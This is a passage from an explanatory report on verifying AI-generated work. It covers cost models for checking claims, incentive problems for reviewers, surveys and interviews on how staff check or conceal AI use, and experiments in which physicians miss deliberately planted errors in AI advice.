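If none of the briefing's 40 claims are checked, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one error. A check reduces a claim's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, which gives the other rows. The last two columns add the checking time to the expected cost of escaped errors, for a cheap error and an expensive one.

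| Routine | Checking time | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one | Total cost if *L* = 100 minutes | Total cost if *L* = 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 minutes | 0.80 | 55% | 80 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Ten random claims | 30 minutes | 0.62 | 47% | 92 minutes | 402 minutes |
| All 40 claims | 120 minutes | 0.08 | 8% | 128 minutes | 168 minutes |

Checking a random sample of claims is never the cheapest option, because the same inequality applies to every claim. If checking one is worth the cost, so is checking all of them. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, reached a similar conclusion about factories. His "all-or-none rule" holds that, under certain conditions, a company minimises its total cost by inspecting either every incoming part or none (SPC for Excel, *Inspecting Supplier Material*). According to Baudin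 (2017), he also condemned sampling incoming batches as a waste of money.

Partial checking can still be worthwhile if the firm doesn't know *p* and needs a sample to estimate it, or if some claims are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose ten of the 40 claims each have a 6.5% chance of being wrong and the other 30 each have a 0.5% chance, which gives the same 0.8 expected errors. If the analyst spends her 30 minutes on the ten risky claims, the chance of an error reaching the client falls to 19%. If she misjudges the risk and checks ten safe ones, it stays at 54%. Tiers can therefore work far better than random sampling, but only if the analyst knows where errors are likely to be.

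The analyst can also delete a claim. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents a theoretical model of readers faced with AI-written papers. Once the cost of checking passes a threshold in this model, checking is never strictly the best choice, and readers either trust a paper or ignore it. When the source for a market-share figure is behind an expensive paywall, the analyst may likewise have to choose between trusting the figure and deleting it.

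A full check of the briefing takes two hours, which the firm should subtract from the time the tool saved on drafting. Ahuja points out that a tool can be worth using even under full review if checking an output takes much less time than producing it. If checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it, the tool saves little or no time.

### Why the analyst's calculation differs from the firm's

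The firm bears the full cost of an escaped error, but the analyst may bear only a share *s* of it, through a bad appraisal or an unpleasant afternoon. If she considers only her own costs, she checks when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

If she bears one tenth of the loss from an error, her break-even is 1,667 minutes instead of 167. When an error would lose the firm 600 minutes, a three-minute check saves the firm almost 11 minutes on average but saves her only about one. She can therefore rationally skip checks that her employer would want. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly models the worker's interests separately from the institution's, and adds the effort of redoing the work when a check finds an error. The worker bears that effort too, which further discourages checking.

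The firm could raise her share of the blame, but a gentler remedy is to set aside paid hours for checking. In the inequality, the three minutes come out of her own evening. If paid hours mean that she also bears only a tenth of the burden of those minutes, *s* appears on both sides and cancels out. She then has reason to check whenever the firm would want her to.

A better model widens the gap between the firm's break-even and the analyst's. If the error rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%, the firm's break-even rises from 167 to 1,667 minutes and the analyst's from 1,667 to 16,667, or almost seven 40-hour weeks. Skipping the check then makes sense for most errors. An unchecked draft from the better model has the same 8% chance of containing an error as a fully checked draft from the old one. The firm would still want checks for errors that could lose it far more than 28 hours, but the analyst would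 have even less reason than before to make them.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that more reliable AI may make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version for workers paid according to the accuracy of their finished output. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes can slow this growth but cannot stop it.

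Suppose the firm pays the analyst a bonus for every claim that turns out to be right. With the illustrative numbers, checking a claim raises the probability that it is right by only 1.8 percentage points, so a three-minute check is worth her time only if the bonus per claim is at least 167 minutes' pay. For two hours of checking, the firm would pay bonuses equal to about 111 hours' pay, mostly for claims that were right before she checked them. With the better model, the bonuses would equal 1,111 hours' pay.

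Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus only when the worker corrects one. If the firm planted errors in 5% of claims, a bonus worth 67 minutes would be enough, because 0.05 × 0.9 × 67 is just over three minutes. The expected bonus for a briefing stays at about 120 minutes, the same as the time spent checking, however accurate the model becomes. Their theory assumes that workers know the error rate and respond only to pay, which describes most professionals crudely. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any that the analyst misses before the client sees the draft.

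### What a second reader adds

If one reader misses 10% of errors and a second reader independently misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. By the same reasoning, ISMP calculates that a double check that detects 95% of errors reduces a 10% error rate to 0.5%. For the briefing, two independent full checks would cut the chance of at least one error from 8% to 0.8%.

The figure depends on the second reader checking every claim. If she checks only one claim in five and approves the rest unchecked, she catches 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the errors that reach her. The pair then lets 8.2% of errors through, compared with 10% for the first reader alone, so the second signature reduces the client's risk only slightly.

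One in five is not an especially pessimistic assumption. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation study, participants performed a median of one of seven double-check items. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of nursing research, that nurses carried out required double checks for anywhere from about half to almost all of the observed doses. They caution that a documented check may not have been independent.

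The first reader may also check less carefully because she knows a colleague will look after her. If her catch rate falls from 90% to 85% and the colleague checks one claim in five, together they miss 12.3% of errors, more than the 10% that one careful reader would miss alone.

A second reader catches fewer of the first reader's misses when the same thing misleads both, even if both are diligent. If each reader independently misses 10% of errors, the pair lets through 1%. If half of the errors the first reader misses come from something that will also fool the second, such as the same misleading website, the pair lets through 5.5%.

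A second reader spends a lot of time for each error she finds, even if she is perfectly independent. She checks claims that someone has already corrected, of which 0.2% are still wrong, so her check saves time overall only if an error that gets through would take up more than 1,667 minutes. The same two hours spent on an unchecked briefing would remove ten times as many errors. This fits ISMP's advice to reserve double checks for a few high-risk tasks and medicines, and not to use them instead of fixing the causes of errors.

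### When drafts outrun reviewers

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer has enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time per output must not exceed the reviewer time available. If twice as many drafts arrive and the hours stay the same, each draft gets half the time.

Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day, enough to check all 40 claims in each of two briefings. AI drafting then doubles the output to four briefings a day, so she checks only 20 claims in each. The chance that any one briefing goes out with an error rises from 8% to 36%, and the expected number of uncaught errors per day rises elevenfold, from 0.16 to 1.76.

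Her records would not show this, because she still checks 80 claims a day and still catches 1.44 errors on average. Naito notes that institutions observe and respond only to the errors they detect, so a manager who counts caught errors would see a stable process. A model ten times as accurate would only bring escaped errors back to about 0.18 a day, roughly where they began, because the firm's extra drafts would offset the whole improvement in accuracy.

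She could instead spend 90 seconds on every claim. This would catch more errors than checking half the claims properly if her catch rate stayed above 45%, but hurried checks may well catch less than that. Naito cites research showing that after promotions reduced patent examiners' time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers helps less if the volume of work keeps growing. In Naito's model, doubling review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years when the review load grows by 30% a year. He has not calibrated the model to real institutions, and he designed it for places such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much people submit. A consultancy can limit its review load by selling fewer briefings.

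### Where the model fails

In the model, errors are independent, but AI errors often share a cause. If the tool misreads one table, every figure it takes from that table may be wrong. Suppose errors always come in groups of four, with the same average of 0.8 errors per briefing. The chance that an unchecked draft contains any error falls from 55% to 18%, but a draft with errors has at least four. Random sampling becomes much more useful, since ten random claims have a 70% chance of including at least one error from a group of four, compared with 25% for a lone error. A rule to check everything after one failure then makes good sense.

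It also assumes that the firm knows *p*, but the error rate varies with the tool, the subject and the type of claim. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the break-even cost of an error could be anywhere from 667 minutes down to 67. Finding no errors in a few checks does little to narrow this range. Even if a quarter of all claims were wrong, ten random claims would all be right about 6% of the time. The firm would need to see roughly 150 correct claims in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 2%.

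The catch rate also varies. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, checking finds the obvious errors first, and deeper verification requires increasingly laborious work such as recalculation or expert advice. The analyst might spot an invented report in 30 seconds but need 20 minutes to establish that a real one used a different definition of the market. A 90% catch rate for three minutes' work is probably optimistic for errors of the second kind. The double-check studies that ISMP lists found rates from 15% to 100%.

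The cost of an escaped error, *L*, varies the most. Most wrong figures in a briefing cause no embarrassment, but a few could lose the client or lead to a lawsuit. Using an average for *L* is reasonable for a firm that can absorb an occasional large loss, but a firm that one error could ruin should check more than the formula implies. The formula also ignores omissions, because *p* covers only the claims on the page. A briefing that leaves out the client's main competitor can therefore pass a full check with a calculated risk of 8%.

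## What staff and managers report in surveys and interviews

The share of people who say they check AI output can be 38% or 96%, depending on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. Interviews reach far fewer people, but they help explain what makes someone check a draft and what staff do when the written rule does not suit the work.

### Ever skipping a check and usually skipping it

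Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They recruited about 1,000 people per country from online panels and aimed to match each country's adult population on age, gender and region. About 32,400 respondents, or two thirds, had jobs. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. KPMG's member firms sell advice on AI governance, so they stand to gain if a survey finds governance lacking.

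Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating the information. Asked how often they had done this, 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said at least sometimes. The question did not specify a time period, so the 66% includes employees who did this only once as well as those who never check a source.

The survey also asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and 56% said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. A journalist could report the same study as "two thirds don't check" or "most people check". If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% usually verify output but have also relied on some without evaluating it, because the 56% who usually verify and the 66% who have relied on unevaluated output add up to 122%. The answers about habits agree quite well, since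 42% rely on unevaluated output at least sometimes and 44% verify no more than sometimes.

More people will also answer yes to an "ever" question the longer they use a tool. If the analyst skips the check on a random 2% of outputs, there is an 87% chance that she will have skipped at least one check after 100 outputs. The 66% could therefore rise in a later survey even if everyone checked as often as before, and it is a poor basis for comparing heavy users with light ones.

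The table also includes two results described earlier, from the interviews in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* and the US survey by Kelley and colleagues.

| What people said | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever relied on output without evaluating it | 66% | Employees using AI, Gillespie and colleagues |
| Do so at least sometimes | 42% | The same |
| Verify accuracy at least rarely | 96% | The same |
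| Verify accuracy most of the time or always | 56% | The same |
| Check at least some of the time | About 75% | US adults, Kelley and colleagues |
| Always verify | 38% | Interviewees, *Calibrated Trust* |

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 56% of employees who use AI had made mistakes in their work because of it. This figure, too, counts anyone who had ever done so; 25% said rarely and 31% said at least sometimes. It covers only mistakes that people noticed and blamed on the tool, and it includes trivial ones that a colleague quickly corrected, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors reach clients.

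Some countries differ from the worldwide averages. In Australia, 57% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 59% had made mistakes because of AI, according to Melbourne Business School. The corresponding figures for the United States were 58% and 57%, according to the CHRO Association, a US body for heads of human resources. Reported reliance on unevaluated output in these two countries was eight or nine points below the worldwide 66%, yet just as many people reported mistakes. One possible reason is that people who check more also find more of their own mistakes.

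### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their effort had shifted from gathering information towards verifying what the tool had gathered.

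The survey does not show that staff would check more if they trusted the tool less, because people may reasonably have more confidence in AI on easy tasks, which also need less thought. Critical thinking is also broader than verification, and includes deciding what to ask for and whether the answer suits the purpose. Still, the result on self-confidence fits a recurring complaint in interviews that people find it hard to check work in subjects they do not know.

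### Who has a policy, and who knows about it

Only about two in five employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know. As in Verì's interviews, these answers reflect awareness of policies as much as their existence, because an employee who has never seen the policy may say there isn't one.

In the same survey, 56% of employees who use AI at work had used AI tools without knowing whether it was allowed. More of them used free public tools for work (70%) than tools their employer provided (42%), though people could choose both. Some of this is unapproved use, meaning that the policy does not permit the tool or the purpose it was used for. The rest is harder to classify, since an employer with no policy has not prohibited anything.

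In the survey, 67% of AI users who said their organisation banned generative AI had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. The share was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% where people did not know if a policy existed, and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance.

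The figures support the claim about compliance much better than the claim about bans. Only employees who use AI answered the question, so the percentages leave out anyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Suppose an office with no policy has 60 AI users, and 33% of them upload sensitive material. If a ban cut the number of users to 10 and 67% of those uploaded sensitive material, the number of people doing so would fall from 20 to about seven, even though the percentage doubled. Organisations may also write policies because staff have already leaked something, and staff who have read a policy may be better at recognising sensitive material.

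### What employees cannot tell a survey

Even honest employees can't report errors they didn't notice, so staff may report checking outputs often and still catch only a small share of the errors. Gillespie and colleagues also asked about verifying accuracy without specifying a method, so someone who only reads a draft to see whether it makes sense may truthfully answer "most of the time".

People also tend to give answers that make them look responsible. The survey was anonymous, but according to its report, the results may still understate complacent and inappropriate use. The same tendency would inflate the share who say they usually verify (56%). Together these biases suggest that checking is less common than reported, though a survey alone can't show by how much.

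Finally, the percentages are shares of staff, but a firm's risk depends on how many outputs go unchecked. Suppose 56 employees each produce five AI-assisted drafts a week and check 90% of them, and 44 heavier users each produce 20 and check 30%. Most of the staff check nearly all their drafts, but only about 44% of all drafts are checked. To estimate the share of outputs checked, a survey would also have to ask how much each person produces.

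### A strict rule and an unapproved chatbot

A guideline at one German software company allows staff to use AI-generated content only after two independent, authorised people have reviewed it and approved it by email. *Between Policy and Practice* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) calls the company Gray Matter Technologies (GMT), a pseudonym. The study covered GMT and two other German organisations, using internal documents and 17 interviews held between March and May 2025. The teams used agile methods, in which developers work in short cycles and adjust their plans as they go.

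Unlike looser policies, GMT's rule specifies how many people must check each snippet and leaves a record that an auditor could find, but it doesn't give reviewers time for the work. If one developer used 30 AI-generated snippets a day and each review took three minutes, her two reviewers would spend a combined three hours a day on her code. Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable because reviewing every snippet would create bottlenecks. Their evidence comes from interviews and documents rather than a count of approval emails, so it can't show how often developers skip the review.

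GMT also keeps a list of approved tools, requires management approval, and has an internal expert group to assess new requests. ChatGPT is not licensed there, yet it was the tool staff used most. This weakens the two-person rule, because a developer who emails two colleagues for approval of something ChatGPT wrote creates written evidence that she used an unapproved tool. She is safer not sending the email, so output from unapproved tools is the least likely to get the required review.

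Staff at the software site of a large carmaker, called Dinoco in the study, reached a different arrangement. The compliance department had approved Microsoft's and GitHub's Copilot tools but not ChatGPT. Under an informal agreement, developers used ChatGPT in their "private time", and several interviewees said they used it for work. Describing the use as private leaves the restriction in place while staff keep using the tool for work, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. The informal agreement also suggests that the practice was no secret, so the mismatch between rule and practice is harder to explain by rule-writers not knowing how the work is done.

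The third organisation, a consultancy with eight employees, licensed ChatGPT and had almost no formal rules. Its staff relied on personal judgement and experience, but interviewees wanted clear, practical and legally sound guidance, especially for less experienced users.

None of the three organisations offered practical training in using the tools for software work. GMT's policy required at least two training sessions a year, but some interviewees had never heard of them and others said the sessions only explained the guideline. An employee could attend them and learn how many approvals code needs without learning where AI-generated code tends to fail.

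### Making a draft safe to send

Staff in small firms may check carefully without any written rule. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers, including lawyers, designers, trainers and shop owners, from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, found that drafting was usually easier than making the draft defensible before a client saw it, which took most of the consequential effort. They call this later stage "release work".

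Staff often checked a text because they might have to answer for it. A sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed correct, they still had to find references to defend it. The links the tool supplied had led to missing pages. Looking for a source after the fact is better than sending a dead link, but it is weaker than an open-minded check, because someone searching for support may stop at the first page that agrees and miss pages that disagree.

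A Kenyan law firm had a more reliable routine. The partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and then consult statutes, government reports and other primary sources. A librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printer whether Parliament had changed the law. The routine grew out of the firm's existing legal practice and specified who did the check and which authoritative source they used.

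Other people managed the risk by limiting what they used AI for. One company head used Google rather than ChatGPT for research. A research and development lead would let AI analyse figures but "never allow it to make financial decisions". A financial consultant instead gave the same prompt to three tools and moved on to another if one seemed wrong.

Besides checking facts, interviewees corrected text that sounded unlike them, handled local words badly or assumed American conditions. A proposal with no false statements can still be useless to a client in Kano if it is written for a market like Chicago's. A rule that covers only accuracy would leave out these checks.

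Staff's knowledge of the subject limited all these efforts. One contractor had used AI to contribute to a joint proposal in a field where they had little experience, and believed the result was better than many experienced people could have managed. A trainer in the power sector warned that people who use AI outside their own field can't review what it produces. Both could be right about their own cases, but the interviews do not include an expert's assessment of the proposal, so it is unclear whether it was good or merely well written.

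Twelve of the 27 interviewees owned or had founded their businesses. An owner bears nearly all the loss from an error that goes uncaught, and the accounts fit the cost model's prediction that owners will check without much prompting. However, the study did not test this prediction, because it did not compare owners' checking rates with employees'. The tools have also changed a great deal since 2023, when one interviewee avoided ChatGPT for current information because its knowledge ended in September 2021.

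The sample also excludes people who gave up using AI. Abdulhamid and colleagues required participants to have used generative AI for work at least three times a week over the previous six months. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, also favoured frequent users when they chose 15 professionals from 235 eligible people in the United States and Canada. Someone who stopped using AI because checking it took longer than doing the job would not appear in either study, although their experience is very important for understanding how much time checking takes.

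### What workers hide and what they defend

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of employees who use AI at work reported using it in non-transparent ways, such as hiding their use of it or presenting its output as their own. A manager or second reader who doesn't know that a model was used has no particular reason to look for invented citations, so concealment can weaken the checks that follow the author's own.

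In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) studied how people choose what to conceal. They analysed 1,250 interviews, each 10 to 15 minutes long, that Claude had conducted and its developer, Anthropic, had published. They used another model to classify whether people tried to stop AI from obscuring some aspect of their work or let it happen.

Workers were much more protective of provenance than of effort, attention or uncertainty. The study uses "provenance" for a worker's ability to explain where the content came from and stand behind it. For every case of workers letting provenance become obscure, there were 1.39 cases of workers defending it by checking citations, verifying claims or refusing to sign what they had not finalised. For effort, attention and uncertainty combined, workers resisted concealment in 50 cases and created or allowed it in 822.

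People may take care over an output's accuracy while hiding how little time it took. Checking was prominent in legal research, debugging and the analysis of research data, where the person whose name is on the work can be held responsible for mistakes. One scientist checked every reference before submitting an application because about half of the quotations did not exist and the reviewers would know the subject. Among scientists, cases of defending provenance outnumbered the opposite by nine to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the general workforce.

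The figures on provenance need particular caution. Two people classified a sample of 50 interviews, and their agreement with the model on provenance was weak, with kappa scores of 0.24 and 0.26 (zero means no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement). They found provenance concerns more often than the model did. Their coding also showed the broader contrast between defending one's authorship and hiding one's effort, so that contrast is more reliable than the exact ratios.

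Workers also chose whom to tell about their AI use. A software developer said that developers openly shared AI tools and techniques with each other but "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished a task in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day free. Managers in such a team would struggle to plan review time, because they would not know how quickly the code was written or how much of it a model wrote. Developers could warn each other about typical errors, but their warnings would never reach the official guidance.

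A technical writer said clients wanted them to use AI, provided that detection software could not identify the result. To catch invented references, the writer asked the AI for the opening sentence of each cited article's first body paragraph. "So far, that always works", the writer said. The test may expose a nonexistent reference if the tool tries to open the article, but a tool that answers from learned patterns can invent the sentence as well as the citation.

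A project lead at a software company said that some colleagues paid less attention in calls, or skipped them, because they expected AI-generated notes afterwards. The lead reviewed the notes and found tasks that the AI had left unassigned or had created from passing remarks. Without a recording, only someone who followed the meeting can check the notes against what was said.

Managers who discover hidden AI use do not necessarily respond with a rule. The owner of a small handyman business realised that a graphic designer was using AI but did not confront her. Instead, the owner began writing instructions as if prompting the AI directly and wondered why the business needed the designer at all. The two therefore had no occasion to discuss what checking the designer did, if any, or whether she should do more.

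Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that if policies require everyone to disclose AI use, people will formally comply but continue to conceal it. They would rather specify which tasks a person must not delegate, which forms of involvement others must be able to inspect, and who may inspect them. Under this approach, the consultancy could require a page number beside every figure, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. Even if the analyst hid her use of AI, her manager could still check the figures. Disclosure would remain useful for other reasons, such as keeping a promise to the client.

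### Who turns a policy into a working rule

The people who turn a general policy into daily practice are often not formally appointed to do so. At the law firm it was the partner and librarian, at Dinoco it was a group of developers, and at the eight-person consultancy each employee decided alone. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes similar improvisation among 30 US technology workers who took part in seven focus groups in October and November 2023.

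Participants felt pressure to adopt generative AI but had little guidance they could use. A content strategist joined a company where colleagues were already using ChatGPT to write for the website with "no guidelines at all". A public relations worker had been trying to get their company to write a policy. Another participant, who wrote internal rules on AI, was rewriting processes almost weekly. An engineer pointed out that guidelines written for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

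Local checking instructions written by one person can reflect that person's job and may leave out errors that staff in other roles usually deal with. Of 35 coded quotations about abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers, who deal with those problems. Communications workers and content writers talked most about factual errors and hallucinations. One content manager gave the example of an AI-suggested blog article on cleaning a microwave filter that has to be thrown away. A lawyer reviewing the article for copyright might approve it, and an engineer might never see it.

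These focus groups are weaker evidence of how many firms lacked a policy. The researchers, from Google, were studying human-like qualities in AI, and one statement they used for discussion was about whether participants had clear guidelines on that topic only. A participant could reasonably report having none while working under a good rule on checking facts. The groups also met less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and many employers have since written policies.

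In the interviews, people seem to check AI outputs for reasons that written policies seldom mention. Policies usually apply whenever someone uses AI, but staff are more careful when a client might challenge the text, when their name is on it, or when they know the subject well enough to notice something odd. This is a sensible way to ration effort, although it can fail when a document is passed to someone else. An analyst may leave a rough market estimate unchecked in an internal note because nobody outside the organisation will read it. A colleague who assumes she checked it may later copy the figure into a client presentation.

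When a rule fits badly, staff may rename the activity, use a private account, return to an ordinary web search or stop using AI for that task instead of openly disobeying. They may also ask for an exception. GMT had a process for this, but some interviewees saw the required assessment as an obstacle to experimenting. Others worried that supervisors would ask uncomfortable questions about their use of AI, especially if it had produced nothing useful. Employees with those worries are unlikely to report that the review rule doesn't work, and managers may take their silence as a sign of success.

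### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the view that all these cases are gaps between a sound rule and a workforce that fails to follow it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and staff of civil society groups. Such people are generally strongly committed to the purpose of their work, so indifference or commercial pressure is a less plausible explanation when their practices differ.

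Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, colleagues and technical limits, rather than applying a principle already fully defined in a document. People first have to recognise a concern as a problem, then judge it important, find a way to act on it, and build the result into the system or its rules. The concern can be lost or narrowed at any of these stages, even when everyone means well.

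The professions involved may also disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some systems scan online escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator may value a system that detects more possible cases, while a support worker may worry about the people it wrongly exposes to police attention. Checking whether the software copied an advertisement correctly would not settle their disagreement, which is about what the advertisement can prove.

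This argument also applies to some office work. The analyst may find that a market share figure matches its source exactly, while a colleague objects that the source's definition of the market is too narrow. If the firm's policy is only to "review for accuracy", each can sincerely claim to have followed it. Calling one of them non-compliant would hide a disagreement that the firm needs to resolve.

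Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account is less persuasive where a rule is exact. GMT's guideline calls for two approvals by email, and a developer who used AI-generated code without them has broken the rule, however good her reasons. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also studied people who design and govern AI systems, whose work leaves more room for judgement than checking whether a quotation appears on page 14. Their account is most useful when a policy uses words such as "review", "accurate" and "appropriate". A firm could give the same draft to the policy's author and three analysts, and ask each to mark what they would check, before it accuses anyone of ignoring those words.

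## Experiments on whether reviewers catch plausible errors

People can still miss an error after agreeing on what to check and checking it. Many of the most informative experiments on how often this happens tested doctors, who know their subject well and have strong reasons to avoid mistakes.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review generative AI's draft replies to patients' messages. The physicians came from 13 sites in a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians. Each physician read 18 messages with draft replies and could edit a draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient.

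Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes significant errors in four of the 18 drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

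*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that, for each of four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four.

These ranges imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four of the 20 physicians made edits without fixing the error, since at most nine sent the draft unedited and at least 13 left the error in. A doctor can make a reply warmer without checking whether the diagnosis fits, so a manager who sees tracked changes can't assume that anyone checked the facts.

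Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Their confidence is understandable, because they had seen 14 good drafts and overlooked most of the errors in the rest. In a search experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, participants also found an AI search tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. When a firm asks its staff whether a tool is safe, they may say yes mainly because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

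The study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%. No comparison group wrote replies without drafts, so the study cannot show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have reduced vigilance, but they did not test this by varying the share of good drafts.

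Two of the four drafts were dangerous mainly because of what they left out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Experience and the source of the advice

More experienced reviewers do better, but wrong advice still misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) assesses the clearest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

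With a correct suggestion, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With a wrong one, the inexperienced readers got only 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones on these cases, but they still got over half of them wrong.

People can also be misled when the tool flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. An office analyst could make a similar error of omission by reading a paragraph less carefully because the software has not highlighted anything in it.

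Some of this deference has little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This is another reason to keep a first reader's conclusions from the second reader.

Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there and 40% of those in which it missed something.

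Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on what kind of error it is. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the AI suggested a provision that was entirely out of scope as when it suggested a near miss. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 28 times, but the direction is clear. An analyst is similarly more likely to question a market share for the wrong industry than one for the right industry in the wrong year.

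### What a trial of trained physicians shows about training

Employers often respond to results like these with training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

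The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unmodified recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

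Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers. The group with unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 90.5% with unmodified advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

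Those averages cover all six cases, but the researchers altered the advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the average score by about 28 points on the affected cases.

The result shows that a 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. As Sánchez puts it, the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. Everyone had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the course, the physicians could have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, which would mean the course halved the loss. They could also have lost the same 14, which would mean it had no effect, or only seven, which would mean it made them easier to mislead.

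A trial of whether training helps physicians catch errors would randomly assign them to take a course or not, then give half of each group flawed advice. Such evidence is scarce. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias in early medical training remains limited.

The 14-point difference is also between physicians who received flawed AI advice and physicians who received better AI advice, so the trial can't show how much worse the flawed advice made physicians than they would have been on their own. Physicians who ignored ChatGPT altogether might have scored below the group with better advice too, because they did without its correct answers.

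### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested adding a nudge to the screen, a cue meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. They randomised 72 physicians, again all with AI training, who evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw the nudge.

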